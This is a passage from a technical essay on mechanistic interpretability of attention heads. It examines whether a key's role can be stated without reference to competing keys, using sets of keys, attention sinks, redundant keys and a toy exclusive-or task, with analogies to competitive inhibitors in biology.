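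A range also tends to reintroduce the competitors in different terms. "After P" means that R is absent. For the redundant keys, the range has to specify whether the text mentions a name once or twice, because masking one mention matters only if there is no other. For a head with a sink, the range has to specify roughly how long the text is, because many weak matches can together outweigh the sink.

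### Sets of keys

A statement about several keys together can do without the competitors outside the set, up to a point. Let $S$ be the set, $a_S$ its total weight, and $\mu_S$ the weighted average of its values. The head's output is

$$o = a_S\,\mu_S + (1 - a_S)\,\mu_{\text{rest}}$$

Competitors outside $S$ affect $a_S$ but not $\mu_S$, because under the softmax their scores don't change the ratios among the weights inside $S$. If $S$ contains A and B, $\mu_S$ is 0.5 whatever the sink's score, which affects only how much of that average reaches the output.

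This division is very useful for a head with a sink. One can say what A and B would contribute if the head read nothing else, and treat the sink as a separate control on the head's strength. The statement about A and B stays correct if the sink's score changes or an experimenter masks the sink.

Treating keys as a set also gives correct predictions when the keys are redundant. A statement about C and D as a pair predicts that masking either one hardly matters but masking both does, which no statement about C alone can do without mentioning D.

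Sets are less helpful in the exclusive-or task. X and Y never occur together, so putting them in one set doesn't explain why the P head attends to neither of them after R. A set that does explain it has to contain both the first letter and the second. These are all the keys that matter, so the statement can't be independent of any relevant key outside the set.

There is also no general rule for choosing the sets. A head that reads 100 keys has more than $10^{30}$ possible sets of keys. A researcher can group keys by meaning, for instance by putting all mentions of a name together, but a grouping that makes sense to a person may not match the one that matters for the head's behavior.

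### The whole head

A statement about the whole head includes all the keys, so it leaves out no competitors. For the P head, the table of scores and values, together with the softmax rule, gives the output for any masking experiment and for every string, including strings that never occur in the task, such as XYQ, where the two letters would cancel out.

This is the most complete of the five statements, and it is surprisingly compact for a one-layer model. At a given reading token, it describes the P head with only two numbers per letter and one rule for combining them. The entry for X doesn't refer to R, whose entry is needed only to calculate what happens in a string that contains both letters. Olah's comparison is apt here, since a table of affinities and an equation for competition also completely describe a binding site.

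The description is much harder to write for a large model, because in later layers a token's score depends on what earlier components have written at its position. Luger and colleagues found that, in a text about Zambia, the odd-one-out head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" where an earlier head had written Zambian features. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A table of features might have predicted this, though a table of tokens could not. But for another head, which selects answers to multiple-choice questions, Luger and colleagues could not find a description precise enough to test against all the examples.

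Even a complete account of one head does not give its contribution to the model's behaviour. The P head separates PX from PY but does not compute the exclusive-or, and the model gets all four strings right only because the R head handles the other two. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam et al., 2025) reports that the roles of individual heads in language models depend on their interactions with other heads, and describes this as low modularity. This dependence would exist even if no head used a softmax, because the model adds the heads' outputs and passes them to later layers. Stating a role for the whole head therefore accounts for competition between keys, but not for dependence between heads.

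### Whether a role must be non-relational

There is an argument for refusing to count anything that depends on competitors as a key's role. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes an ambitious hope for interpretability, which is to read a neural network as one reads a computer program, with a description that doesn't depend on context. The natural building blocks for such a description are the network's learned parameters, since they are the same for every input. Applied to an attention head, the argument runs as follows:

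1. A component's role should be the same in every context.
2. The effect of a key on the output varies with its competitors, and these vary with the context.
3. So a key's role cannot include its effect on the output, and must consist of its score and value.

Someone who shares Shlegeris's standard could accept the first two steps but conclude instead that single keys have no role worth stating, because a score alone predicts so little.

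One objection is that biologists routinely describe roles in relation to other things. A competitive inhibitor, for example, occupies an enzyme's active site and keeps out the molecule the enzyme normally acts on. It may do nothing else there. Without mentioning the excluded molecule, a biologist would have to say that the inhibitor has no function, and could not explain why the reaction speeds up when it is removed.

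The same is true of an attention sink. In the running example, masking the sink raises the output from 0.2 to 0.5. From the sink alone, one would expect no change, because its value is close to zero and its score matters only relative to other scores. Any account of the sink that predicts the increase has to mention the keys whose influence the sink limits.

The argument is wrong to equate "the same in every context" with "without reference to anything else", because a relational statement can hold in every context. For example, "a sink with a value of zero halves the head's output when the other keys' exponentiated scores add up to its own" refers to competitors in general, yet is true for every text and every set of competitors. The same rule determines the sink's effect in every context, though the effect varies.

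In biology, an inhibitor has a recognized function partly because the molecules it competes with are few and known. A key in a long text, by contrast, may compete with thousands of others, most of them irrelevant, so saying that its effect depends on all of them is correct but uninformative. A relational role is useful only if a few competitors, or a single total such as the combined strength of the other keys, account for most of the variation in the key's effect. This is true of sinks and of the odd-one-out head's lists of cities, but nobody has yet checked whether it is true of most heads in large models.
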